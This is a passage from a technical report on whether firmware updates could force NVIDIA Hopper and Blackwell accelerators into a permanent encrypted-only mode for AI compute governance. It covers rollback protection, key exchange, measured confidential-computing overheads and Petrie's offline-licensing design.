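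Secure boot alone lets the owner reinstall an older firmware version, because NVIDIA's signature on it remains valid. Rollback protection stops this by comparing the firmware's version number with a minimum stored in the chip. New firmware cannot add this check by itself, because it would not be running when the old firmware loaded. Code that runs earlier in boot, and that the owner cannot replace, must read the stored minimum and reject any firmware with a lower version number.

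On the H100, this check would have to cover the GSP firmware as well as the VBIOS. The IBM and Ohio State researchers found that GSP firmware usually arrives with the driver, so an operator could escape the restriction by loading an old driver unless the FSP also rejected older signed versions of the GSP firmware.

The evidence that Hopper has rollback protection is good but incomplete. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud mention fuses that control microcode revocation, and NVIDIA warns that owners cannot go back to older HGX Hopper firmware after installing version 1.8.0. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that CC mode addresses. But a confidential computing customer can deal with old firmware by rejecting its attestation report. An encrypted-only mode requires the chip itself to reject old firmware, including any supplied with the driver.

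### Memory that the owner cannot rewrite

The chip must retain the minimum firmware version and any settings that keep encrypted-only mode on when it loses power. If the owner can rewrite them, the owner can turn the mode off.

The H100 keeps its confidential computing (CC) setting in an EEPROM attached to the accelerator, and the host's administrator can change the setting by design. New firmware could ignore commands to change it, but someone with physical access might still rewrite the EEPROM directly.

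NVIDIA could avoid part of this problem by building the encrypted-only rule into the signed firmware, so that there would be no setting to change. It could also protect information specific to one accelerator, such as the identity of its guarantee processor, by storing it with an authentication tag computed with the fused secret. Altering the information would invalidate the tag. But an attacker could still save a copy of the memory, including its valid tag, and restore it later.

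Preventing that requires at least one record that can change in only one direction. Fuses work well because nobody can reset them. An update could use them only if the chip has spare fuses that the firmware can burn after sale.

### Negotiating keys

Two devices that have never shared a secret need a way to agree on a session key over a link that an attacker may be watching. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the H100's driver and firmware use a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In its simplest form, both sides know a public number g and a large prime p. One side picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the other picks b and sends g^b mod p, and both can then compute

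shared secret = g^(ab) mod p

An eavesdropper sees the two messages but cannot feasibly work out the shared secret. On the H100, the GSP handles the accelerator's side of the exchange. The two sides derive 44 keys from the secret: 32 for the copy engines, six for the GSP and six for SEC2.

Firmware can supply the program that negotiates encryption keys if the chip already has a programmable processor that the operator cannot control. The processor's speed matters little because keys are rarely negotiated. Without such a processor, an outside device would have to load keys into the accelerator, and anyone watching the link could copy them.

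For an encrypted-only mode, new firmware would have to make the H100 demand a certificate from the device it connects to and accept only an approved guarantee processor. In the exchange that *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes, the accelerator proves its identity to the driver, but the driver does not have to prove its identity to the accelerator. That suits confidential computing, where the customer controls the driver's virtual machine, but for governance it would let an operator run NVIDIA's driver on any suitable host and receive valid keys. Firmware could probably make this change, because SPDM, the standard behind the exchange, supports identity checks in both directions and the H100 can already verify signatures.

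### Random numbers

The secret number in a key exchange must be unpredictable. If an attacker can guess it, they can calculate the session keys from unencrypted messages.

Repeated keys are just as dangerous. AES-GCM does not need random nonces, so NVIDIA's system can use a counter, which can safely restart after a reset as long as the key is new. If a poor random number generator produced the same key twice, the accelerator would reuse nonces with that key and expose the traffic.

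The H100 must already have a source of random numbers for its key exchange. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud also list FIPS 140-3 Level 2 cryptography among Hopper's features, and this US government standard covers random number generation.

On a chip without a random number generator, firmware might collect randomness from small variations in timing, but the quality of that randomness would be hard to guarantee. Firmware could also combine the fused secret with a counter that never goes backwards, but the counter would need protected memory. Or the guarantee processor could generate every session key and encrypt it for the accelerator, which would then need a way to reject old key messages that an attacker had recorded and resent.

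### A checklist for any accelerator

An accelerator that lacks secure boot, enforceable rollback protection or a trustworthy identity is a poor candidate for an encrypted-only update, even if its encryption is fast. A missing encryption engine affects only one link, a link the owner may be able to do without. The checks on engines and gates therefore apply to each link separately, and the device at the far end needs matching encryption.

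| Question | If the answer is no, can firmware make up for it? | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Can hardware encrypt this link at a useful speed? | Only for light traffic, or by disabling the link | Yes for PCIe; no dedicated engine for NVLink |
| Can hardware block every plaintext route into and out of the chip? | Only by disabling the link | Largely, in CC mode; some registers remain visible |
| Does each chip have a secret key that its maker can vouch for? | Rarely, and only with supervised registration | Yes, in fuses |
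| Does fixed code reject firmware that the maker has not signed? | No | Yes |
| Does the chip reject old firmware, including any supplied with the driver? | No, unless earlier protected code already checks versions | Probably for the VBIOS; unclear for driver-supplied firmware |
| Can the chip store a record that its owner cannot change or restore to an earlier state? | Partly, by building settings into signed firmware | Fuses exist; unclear whether any are available |
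| Can a protected processor negotiate keys and check who receives them? | Yes, if a suitable programmable processor exists | Yes for negotiation; the check on the recipient would be new |
| Does the chip have a reliable source of random numbers? | Sometimes, with weaker assurance | Almost certainly |

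## Which links can Hopper and Blackwell encrypt, and at what cost?

Hopper accelerators can encrypt their traffic with the host over PCIe, but not their traffic with each other over NVLink. Blackwell accelerators can encrypt both if no more than eight share a confidential virtual machine. On both generations, CC mode blocks direct exchange between an accelerator and a network card, so data bound for another server must pass through the host.

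| Link | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe to the host | Encrypted, by software on the host and hardware on the accelerator | The same; full hardware encryption (TDISP/IDE) is planned |
| NVLink, one accelerator per virtual machine | Blocked | Unavailable |
| NVLink, several accelerators per virtual machine | Plaintext, in Protected PCIe mode | Encrypted in hardware, for up to eight |
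| NVLink across a 72-accelerator rack | No such product | No documented support |
| PCIe directly to a network card | Blocked | Blocked |

### PCIe and the bounce buffer

In CC mode, the host processor blocks every device, including the accelerator, from accessing the confidential virtual machine's memory. The driver therefore moves data through a bounce buffer, an area of host memory that the accelerator can access. To send a batch of training data, the driver encrypts it with AES-GCM on the host processor and copies the result into the bounce buffer. The accelerator's copy engines fetch it over PCIe, check its authentication tag, decrypt it and write the plaintext into protected memory on the accelerator. Results return by the reverse process.

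The accelerator's main memory is not encrypted. It sits in the same package as the chip, and *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog) explains that designers assume an attacker could not tap connections that small. Leaving the memory unencrypted lets computation run at almost full speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that a B300, a later Blackwell chip, multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed with CC mode on.

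Transfers from host to accelerator are much slower with CC mode on. Yin and Wang measured 55 gigabytes per second on both an H200 and a B300 with it off. With it on, the rate fell to 10 on the H200 and about 11 on the B300. Yang and colleagues measured 3 gigabytes per second on an H100, with the host's processor fixed at a low clock speed. One core of that processor could encrypt 3.36 gigabytes per second, so the host's encryption probably limited the transfer rate.

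When Yin and Wang switched off the host processor's AES instructions on a newer host, the combined speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second. Switching off only the fastest version of those instructions reduced the speed by only 3.4%, so a faster cipher would hardly have helped. They attribute the speed limit to the small number of secure channels in the copy engines. A program that opens one session with the accelerator gets one slow path, however many transfers it starts at once. Several processes, each with its own session, together reached 34 gigabytes per second on the B300.

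In CC mode, the usual loader took 287 seconds to put a 59-gibibyte model on the B300. Yin and Wang's loader, which spreads the work over eight sessions opened in advance, took 8.4 seconds.

Encryption could also interrupt long jobs, because each copy engine channel numbers its messages to avoid repeating a nonce, and NVIDIA warns that transfers fail when the numbers run out. In Protected PCIe mode, the only remedy in the August 2025 release was to restart the virtual machine. The nonce has 96 bits, and a counter that used all of them would not run out during any training run, so part of the nonce is presumably fixed. NVIDIA does not say how long a channel can run before its numbers run out.

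### NVLink on Hopper

NVIDIA announced that it had removed NVLink encryption from Protected PCIe, while a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* says that the mode does not support NVLink encryption at all. These statements seem to conflict, but both can be true if NVIDIA dropped the feature before any customer could use it.

The earlier releases support this. During early access in 2023, according to a reply in the forum thread *Use CC in multi-GPU system (with NvSwitch)*, users could assign several H100s to one confidential virtual machine, but the accelerators would work independently, without NVLink. When NVIDIA later opened early access to Protected PCIe, its release notes said that NVLinks "will now be enabled" on eight-accelerator servers. The general release runs NVLink in plaintext. None of these releases has the encrypted transfers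 that NVIDIA described in its March 2023 talk. A private preview may have had them, since the user who started the Blackwell thread had heard that Hopper's NVLink encryption had "huge overheads".

A 2025 study cited in the blog post *GPU Confidential Computing* hints at how large those overheads might have been. In that study, training spread over several Hopper accelerators slowed by up to 41 times. That figure may not reflect NVIDIA's own design, because Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found only one earlier paper on several Hopper accelerators in CC mode, and it used emulated drivers.

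In another forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether a physical attacker could compromise the plaintext on NVLink. A respondent confirmed that this was possible, but added that NVLink is proprietary and that an attacker would struggle to obtain equipment that can decode it. This is somewhat reassuring for a customer worried about eavesdropping, but much less useful for governance, where the operator already owns other accelerators and NVSwitches that can communicate over NVLink.

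### NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell's encryption circuits are in NVLink itself, so its traffic needs no bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on four B200s:

| Measurement | Change with encryption on |
|---|---|
| Bulk transfers by the copy engines | 11–12% slower |
| Bulk transfers by the arithmetic units | 18% slower |
| Delay for a small write to another accelerator | 14.5 microseconds, up from 3.7 |
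| All-reduce, which adds up results from all accelerators | 185 to 156 gigabytes per second |

The reported loss for all-reduce is 10%, but the speeds reported in the same source imply 16%. The difference matters because all-reduce combines gradients in training.

Encryption does not seem to cause most of the extra delay. Verma and Drean found that each small exchange between accelerators took 10 to 15 microseconds longer in confidential mode on Blackwell, and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper, which does not encrypt NVLink traffic. They attribute the delay to work that NVIDIA's firmware does before each exchange. If they are right, NVIDIA could reduce it with new firmware.

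An NVSwitch can normally add up the accelerators' results itself, which saves traffic and computing time. On Blackwell the switch receives only encrypted data, so the accelerators have to do the additions. Verma and Drean think this partly explains why servers with several accelerators lose more performance on Blackwell than on Hopper, where the switch still handles plaintext. However, in August 2025 NVIDIA listed the programming interfaces for this kind of switch function as unsupported in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode too.

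Yin and Wang found that an operator can assign a B300 server's eight accelerators to virtual machines in groups of one, two, four or eight. They measured 510 gigabytes per second over NVLink inside a confidential virtual machine with two accelerators. A fault in the host's software kept them from testing computation on all eight, but Asad and Grunseid ran eight-accelerator jobs with NVLink encryption on, as did Verma and Drean.

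Yin and Wang also point out that the attestation reports available to the user of a confidential virtual machine do not cover Fabric Manager, the host program that sets the routes through the NVSwitches, or the routes themselves. The user can confirm that NVLink is encrypted, but not where the switches could send the traffic. This makes it more important, in an encrypted-only mode, that the accelerator itself controls which partners get keys.

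### Hardware encryption for PCIe

TDISP and IDE would together remove the bounce buffer, so the host processor would no longer have to encrypt the data or make an extra copy of it. TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine verify an accelerator and then give it direct read and write access to the machine's protected memory. IDE encrypts the data in hardware as it crosses PCIe.

TDISP/IDE needs a compatible host processor and PCIe switches, as well as suitable firmware and drivers from NVIDIA. In their August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this option only for Blackwell. They list it as an alternative to bounce buffers in one chapter and say in another that it can be used "in the future".

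The technology was still not in normal use in 2026. Asad and Grunseid say that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their B200 system. Verma and Drean were waiting for support in other parts of the system, such as the Linux kernel. Hopper owners cannot wait for similar support, because adopting the technology would mean replacing hardware, as Yang and colleagues note.

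With TDISP/IDE enabled, a guarantee processor placed between the host and the accelerator could inspect the traffic only if it were an endpoint of the encrypted connection. Otherwise, it would receive only ciphertext.

### Traffic between servers

In an ordinary cluster, a network card reads gradients directly from the accelerator's memory over PCIe, a method NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. CC mode blocks this on both Hopper and Blackwell. According to Asad and Grunseid, data instead goes from the accelerator to its host, then to the other host, and then to the receiving accelerator, passing through a bounce buffer at each end.

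The detour through the confidential virtual machine is compatible with an encrypted-only mode, because the accelerator itself sends and receives only encrypted data. The virtual machine decrypts the data and can encrypt it again for the network. This is slower, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure by how much.

Their training results allow a rough estimate. One of their jobs trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, with a step taking 15.8 seconds in CC mode. Suppose that several such servers trained one model together and combined their gradients after every step. With two bytes per gradient, each accelerator would hold

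41 × 10^9 × 2 ÷ 8 ≈ 10 gigabytes

In an all-reduce across many servers, each accelerator sends and receives almost twice that amount, or about 20 gigabytes each way. At 10 gigabytes per second, this takes 2 seconds if sending and receiving overlap fully and 4 if they don't overlap at all. With CC mode off, the transfer would take 0.4 to 0.8 seconds over the same PCIe connection. The detour would add perhaps 10 to 20% to each step, less any transfer time that the software can overlap with computation.

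The overhead could be higher than this estimate. Elsewhere in their paper, Asad and Grunseid report a PCIe speed of only 3.5 gigabytes per second in CC mode, at which the exchange would take 6 to 12 seconds. The estimate also leaves out the second encryption for the network. Training that exchanges data more than once per step would slow down more.

If both the accelerator and the network card supported TDISP, they could exchange data directly again inside the protected environment. Until both do, training across servers in CC mode is possible in principle, but no one has published measurements of it at scale.

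### Why small transfers suffer most

Every transfer through the bounce buffer includes a fixed delay that doesn't depend on the transfer's size. Asad and Grunseid measured the speed of transfers of different sizes on a B200 in CC mode, and dividing each size by its speed gives the time the transfer took.

| Size of transfer | Speed (gigabytes per second) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kilobytes | 0.13 | 32 microseconds |
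| 64 kilobytes | 1.86 | 35 microseconds |
| 1 megabyte | 7.21 | 145 microseconds |
| 64 megabytes | 9.64 | 7,000 microseconds |

A simple formula fits these results well:

time ≈ 30 microseconds + size ÷ (10 gigabytes per second)

The fixed 30 microseconds make up almost all of the time for a 4-kilobyte transfer, but less than half a percent for a 64-megabyte one. The cipher accounts for only 3 to 6 of those microseconds, according to Asad and Grunseid, and part of the rest is present even without encryption. Yin and Wang timed tiny transfers from a B300 to its host at 17 microseconds with CC mode off and 40 with it on.

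Commands are also small transfers. The host starts each calculation on the accelerator with a command called a kernel launch. On Asad and Grunseid's B200, CC mode increased the time per launch from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token can require nearly 200 launches. In a test program that imitated this work, a step took 2.6 milliseconds with CC mode off and 6.4 with it on.

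Most of that loss is avoidable. NVIDIA's software can record a sequence of launches as a "CUDA graph" and replay it with one command. With the whole step recorded this way, the test program took 2.50 milliseconds with CC mode off and 2.59 with it on.

CC mode also makes the host program wait until a requested result has finished transferring, whereas normally it can prepare the next step during the transfer. The accelerator may therefore sit idle between steps. Some inference software now does the waiting in a separate thread so the main program can continue.

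Even 5,000 launches would take up only about 1% of a 14-second training step. At 31 microseconds each, the higher figure that Asad and Grunseid found with eight accelerators, they would take about 0.16 seconds. Most of the slowdown in training comes from traffic between accelerators.

### Inference

NVIDIA claims that Blackwell in CC mode keeps up to 98% of its normal inference performance. Independent measurements show that this is achievable, but only with software adapted to CC mode.

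Measured performance losses on Hopper differ widely. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found a loss below 7% for most requests and traced it to PCIe transfers. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that requests took 21% to 30% longer, depending on the model.

The table gives further results. "Adapted" means that the software had changes intended to reduce the cost of CC mode.

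| Source | Accelerators | Model and workload | Software | Cost of CC mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | 1 H200 | Qwen3.6-27B | Default | 11% fewer tokens per second |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests at once | Default | 21% fewer tokens per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests at once | Default | 39% fewer tokens per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, up to 32 requests at once | Adapted | Under 1% |
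| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | Adapted | About 3% fewer tokens per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | Adapted | 14% fewer tokens per second |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Kimi K2.6, 32 long requests at once | Default | 49% longer per token |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Kimi K2.6, one short request | Default | 118% longer per token |

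On eight accelerators, encryption slows short answers more than long ones because reading the prompt produces a burst of NVLink traffic, and a short answer leaves little other work to spread that delay over. Splitting a model across fewer accelerators also reduces the slowdown. On four B200s, encryption slowed MiniMax-M2.7 by only 1.5%, and the model still produced 94% as many tokens per second as on eight.

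These figures call for some caution because most of the people who measured them work for companies that offer confidential computing, and many of the results come from a single run. Still, the authors had no evident reason to exaggerate the losses, and all three groups explain the losses in much the same way.

The percentage of performance lost to encryption can also grow as accelerators get faster. With the same software and workload, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000, a slower Blackwell card, and about 26% on the B300. The B300 finished its calculations sooner, while the fixed delays stayed the same. Until TDISP/IDE arrives, a permanent encrypted mode may therefore reduce performance by a larger percentage on each new generation.

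### Training

On a single accelerator, CC mode slows training much less when batches are large. Yang and colleagues trained six image-recognition models on an H100. With 64 images per batch, CC mode reduced throughput by 24% on average and by 36% in the worst case. With 1,024 images per batch, the average reduction was 7.3%, because each step did more computation for every transfer and launch.

There are two sets of results for language models on eight accelerators. Asad and Grunseid report how much longer a step took, and the table converts their figures into lost throughput for comparison with Verma and Drean's.

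| Source | Accelerators | NVLink | Job | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Plaintext | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Plaintext | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 32% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Encrypted | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Encrypted | The same model, 8-bit numbers | 19% |
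| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Encrypted | 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 10% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Encrypted | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Encrypted | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 30% |

LoRA adapts an existing model by training a small set of added weights. Each step needs less computation but much of the same coordination, so CC mode takes a larger share of the time. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token.

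Asad and Grunseid's headline range for training is 10 to 13% more time per step with CC mode on, but this excludes their 8-bit run, which took 24% longer. The 8-bit run was slower than the 16-bit run even with CC mode off, so it was probably not well tuned. The differences between their results and Verma and Drean's may come from the accelerators, the training software or the jobs themselves.

Verma and Drean's two Hopper (H200) training jobs, which left NVLink in plaintext, lost about as much performance as their two Blackwell jobs, which encrypted it, although the Hopper and Blackwell jobs used different models. Most of the slowdown from an encrypted-only mode may therefore come from CC mode as a whole rather than from encrypting NVLink.

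A developer who loses 12% of throughput needs about 14% more accelerators to finish in the same time, and one who loses 21% needs about 27% more. That is a large cost for a company that spends billions on accelerators, but it would not stop the company from training. However, none of these tests involved more than one server, and frontier training runs use thousands.

CC mode also turns off the performance counters that developers use to find slow parts of a program, because an attacker could use the counters to infer what the chip is doing. NVIDIA's devtools setting makes the counters available again, but an accelerator in that setting fails attestation. If the encrypted mode were permanent, developers would need either an approved way to tune programs or separate machines to tune them on.

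### Which servers could run encrypted-only today

No NVIDIA mode yet permanently rejects plaintext. Whether existing software can at least encrypt the workload data on every link a server uses depends mainly on how many accelerators have to work together.

| Server | Could every link in use be encrypted? | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one accelerator per virtual machine | Yes | NVLink; direct network transfers |
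| Hopper, eight accelerators in Protected PCIe mode | No, NVLink is in plaintext | – |
| B200 or B300, one accelerator per virtual machine | Yes | NVLink; direct network transfers |
| B200 or B300, up to eight accelerators per virtual machine | Yes | Direct network transfers; additions inside NVSwitch |
| GB200 or GB300 NVL72 rack | No documented way | Unknown |

An eight-accelerator Hopper server could switch to encrypted-only operation by giving each accelerator its own virtual machine, which NVIDIA has supported since August 2025. The server would in effect become eight separate machines. The accelerators could still exchange data through the host at around 10 gigabytes per second in each direction. That is about 2% of NVLink's bandwidth, which is 900 gigabytes per second for both directions combined. The software would also need work. When Yin and Wang disabled NVLink on their B300 server,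 NVIDIA's communication library fell back to a network protocol that ran at about 10 megabytes per second.

Such a server could still run any model that fits on one accelerator, and might lose little inference performance. It would be poorly suited to training large models, which requires constant data exchange between accelerators. That may be acceptable or even desirable for some governance purposes, for example if a regulator wanted to allow inference on older chips but not large training runs.

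An eight-accelerator B200 or B300 server is the best candidate for encrypted-only links. It could train or run models on all eight accelerators with every link encrypted, with roughly the overheads in the tables above. A cluster of these servers could also train a single model, but traffic between servers would have to take the slower route through the hosts.

The NVL72 racks are the main gap on Blackwell. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes have no entry for GB200 or GB300, and when NVIDIA described confidential computing on Blackwell in 2026, it named the RTX PRO 6000, HGX B200 and HGX B300. The obstacle may be the host rather than the accelerator, because the racks use NVIDIA's Grace processors, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say that CC mode relies on protections in AMD or Intel processors. The Blackwell chips in a rack may well contain the same encryption circuits as a B200, but an encrypted-only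 mode for 72 of them would need host support and key management that NVIDIA has not documented.

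## How could an update make encryption compulsory and keep it so?

In NVIDIA's confidential computing (CC) mode, the accelerator's owner decides whether encryption is on and who holds the keys. An update that made encryption compulsory would have to take both decisions away from the owner and stop the owner from going back to the older firmware.

### Why CC mode leaves the owner in control

The host's administrator can turn CC mode off with a script and a reset. NVIDIA treats this as ordinary use, and its August 2025 release notes include a driver setting for servers where some virtual machines run with the mode off.

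Locking the mode on would not be enough, because an operator could encrypt every byte and still send the accelerator any work it liked without involving the guarantee processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that encryption covers every request and response that enters or leaves the accelerator. But the other end of the link is the host, which runs NVIDIA's driver in a confidential virtual machine that the owner can start.

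The accelerator could prevent this by checking who is at the other end, but the evidence suggests that it doesn't. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two rounds of attestation: the host verifies the accelerator before creating virtual machines, and the user verifies it again from inside one. Both rounds check only the accelerator, as does the identity check in the key exchange that *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes. In that paper's experiment, the H100 agreed keys with a driver whose code the researchers had altered, which also suggests that it doesn't check the driver. This is not conclusive, since there could be an undocumented check that an altered driver still passes.

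Even checking the driver would not solve the problem. NVIDIA gives the same driver to all its customers, so a genuine driver does not show that a guarantee processor is present. The accelerator has to recognise the guarantee processor itself.

### Petrie's design for offline licensing

The closest worked-out plan for imposing a lasting restriction by update concerns licences rather than encryption. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes firmware that stops an AI chip from working unless the chip has an unused licence from a regulator. Petrie took the idea, called offline licensing, from two reports published in January 2024 and looked for the simplest version that firmware alone could implement.

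A licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The regulator signs it. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles. At about 1.8 billion cycles per second, an H100 would use that up in

10^15 ÷ (1.8 × 10^9) ≈ 5.6 × 10^5 seconds, or 6.4 days

After secure boot, the firmware looks for a licence and checks its signature with the regulator's public key. That key is part of the firmware, so NVIDIA's signature on the firmware also protects the key from alteration. If the licence is valid, the chip records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally until the meter reaches zero. Without a valid licence, the chip will not compute.

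Petrie's design needs three hardware features:

- a check that the chip's maker signed the firmware
- protection against rollback to older firmware
- memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot easily change

The memory records which licences the chip has used. Petrie would prefer to keep this record in unused fuses, but he guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used up one fuse, 100 fuses would last 640 days with licences of the size in his example. He therefore suggests issuing larger licences less often.

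He also offers a fallback for chips without suitable memory. Each time such a chip starts, it generates a request containing random data and waits for the regulator to sign it. An old reply cannot match a new request, so the chip does not need to keep a record of past licences. An encrypted-only mode could work the same way, with the regulator replaced by the guarantee processor, which could reply at once because it is in the same server.

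Petrie infers from NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL that the H100 has all three features. According to the brief, a separate security controller authenticates the contents of the accelerator's firmware memory before the accelerator can start, with rollback protection and key revocation. This strengthens the case that Hopper can reject an old VBIOS. But the H100 NVL is a PCIe card, so the brief is less direct evidence about the H100s in eight-accelerator servers.

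Petrie estimated that licensing could reach new and already sold chips within a year, with a proof of concept after three months and a more robust version after six. He called these estimates rough because the work depends on chip details that NVIDIA does not publish. An encrypted-only mode would be harder because encryption has to work on every link while the chip runs at full speed, and a new device has to hold the keys. Licensing only has to stop the chip from computing. However, NVIDIA has already written most of the encryption code for CC mode.

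Petrie accepts that his design is vulnerable to physical attacks, but argues that they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That argument is reasonable for a smuggler with a warehouse of accelerators, but weaker for a state. An encrypted-only mode would have the same weakness, since NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that CC mode protects against.

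Several of the parts have since appeared, mostly for other purposes. NVIDIA has released Hopper firmware that it does not support rolling back, and has enabled NVLink encryption on the B200. Petrie and colleagues later proposed combining new firmware with tamper-evident casings for existing H100s. None of this shows how well a firmware restriction would resist owners determined to remove it.

### The conversion, step by step

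An encrypted-only update could combine NVIDIA's existing CC functions with Petrie's method for keeping a restriction in place. The table's right-hand column is inference from how the H100 works and from Petrie's design, not a published NVIDIA plan.

| Step | What NVIDIA already does | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write firmware that never opens a plaintext path | Closes plaintext paths when CC mode is on | Closing them at every start, whatever the stored setting |
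| 2. Sign the firmware | Signs all its accelerator firmware | Nothing |
| 3. Install it | Distributes VBIOS and driver updates | Installing a guarantee processor first |
| 4. Wait at startup for an approved peer | Agrees session keys with the driver | Checking the peer's certificate |
| 5. Raise the minimum firmware version | Does this on some other chips, and probably on the H100 | Covering the firmware that comes with the driver |
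| 6. Attest the new state | Reports identity, firmware and mode | Reporting the minimum version and the approved peer |

The new firmware would ignore the stored CC setting and drop the devtools option. On Hopper, it would also have to keep NVLink closed and drop Protected PCIe, a mode that leaves NVLink in plaintext. The accelerator would have to refuse plaintext even when something goes wrong, including when it fails to start and loads a backup copy of its firmware.

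If the new firmware is installed before the guarantee processor, the accelerator will have nothing it is allowed to communicate with.

NVIDIA would also have to decide how the accelerator recognises an approved peer. One option is to put the public key of a certifying authority in the firmware, as Petrie does with the regulator's key. The accelerator would then accept any guarantee processor with a certificate from that authority, so a technician could easily replace a broken one. But a key stolen from one guarantee processor might work with every accelerator until the authority found a way to revoke it. The other option is to pair each accelerator with one guarantee processor. A stolen key would affect only the accelerators paired with the processor it came from, but every replacement would need a secure way to change the pairing.

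At startup, the accelerator would allow only the messages needed to identify a peer and agree on keys. It would send its certificate and a random number. The guarantee processor would reply with its own certificate and a signature over that number. The accelerator would check the certificate, then check that the signature matched the number it had just sent, which rules out a recorded reply. If both checks passed, the two devices would agree on a session key and only then start to exchange workload data. If either check failed, the accelerator would report an error and keep waiting.

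CC mode already includes a pause of this kind, but users can end it themselves by marking the accelerator as ready.

The driver would still have to send commands, so the guarantee processor could not replace it. The guarantee processor could hold the accelerator's keys, decrypt all the traffic, inspect it and pass it on. In CC mode, a single session over PCIe carries about 10 gigabytes per second, so a device serving eight accelerators would have to handle about 80. That is close to the 100 gigabytes per second that Petrie and Aarne give for current network cards. A less demanding option is for the guarantee processor to approve a particular host and let the host's driver exchange keys with the accelerator directly. The guarantee processor would still control which machines can use the accelerator, but it could no longer inspect what they send.

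B200 and B300 accelerators also exchange encrypted data over NVLink. The guarantee processor would have to approve those connections too, or each accelerator would have to check that its neighbours run the new firmware.

Attestation would confirm that the conversion had worked. Today's attestation reports show which firmware an accelerator is running, but the owner could install different firmware the next day. Petrie proposes adding to the report the minimum firmware version that the accelerator will accept. A regulator could then conclude that the accelerator will keep rejecting older firmware, as long as nobody has tampered with the hardware and the approved firmware has no serious flaws. Without this addition, the regulator would need frequent reports from every accelerator.

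None of these steps would bind NVIDIA. Rollback protection rejects only older versions, so NVIDIA could still sign a newer one that allows plaintext. Petrie warns that someone could steal the signing key or persuade an employee to add a back door. For licences, he suggests requiring signatures from several regulators. Firmware is harder to protect this way because the fixed code in accelerators already sold checks only for NVIDIA's signature.

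### Keeping the old firmware out

NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, a page in the documentation for its automotive chips, explains in detail how the company prevents rollback there. Each firmware image carries a version number inside the part that NVIDIA signs. The chip holds a minimum version in fuses, and the firmware may start only if

version in the firmware ≥ version in the fuses

After a newer version starts successfully, the chip can burn more fuses to raise the minimum firmware version it will accept. Each increase uses one bit of the fuses set aside for updates after sale, so a 32-bit field allows 32 increases, enough for eight years at one every three months. NVIDIA could make the fuses last longer by raising the minimum only when an old version is dangerous.

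A compulsory mode would require two changes to the automotive system. First, the chip raises its minimum firmware version after sale only if the device's manufacturer opts in, and an encrypted-only update could not leave that choice to the accelerator's owner. Second, the firmware for some of the chip's small internal processors checks its own version, which cannot stop old firmware that NVIDIA wrote without the check. The code that loads the firmware could check the version instead, but NVIDIA lists that check as "to be determined".

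Some evidence suggests that NVIDIA already uses one-way updates on data centre hardware. NVIDIA warns owners who use confidential computing with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later that going back to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". NVIDIA (2025) uses the same words about going back to versions before 40.45.1020 in its notes for the ConnectX-8 network card. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the management firmware for its switches also gained support for a minimum security version for all components.

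However, "not supported" could mean either that the chip rejects the old firmware or only that NVIDIA won't help if the old firmware causes trouble. NVIDIA's *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade* suggests the second meaning, because it tells administrators of the DGX H100, NVIDIA's own eight-accelerator server, how to install older firmware by setting a flag on the server's management controller. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* still listed the procedure in July 2026. But the flag may only switch off a version comparison in the update software, in which case a minimum version stored in fuses would still stop the old firmware from starting.

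NVIDIA clearly has a policy of one-way updates, but it is less clear whether an H100 prevents its owner from reverting to older firmware. An independent laboratory could test this by installing version 1.8.0 on a Hopper server, forcing the installation of 1.7.1 and checking whether the accelerators start.

The laboratory should also try an old driver, since the driver usually includes the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP). If the accelerators accept the old GSP firmware, NVIDIA could perhaps prevent this by signing new GSP firmware with a new key and changing the code that checks it to reject the old key. That would work only if an update can change that code and rollback protection then stops the change from being undone.

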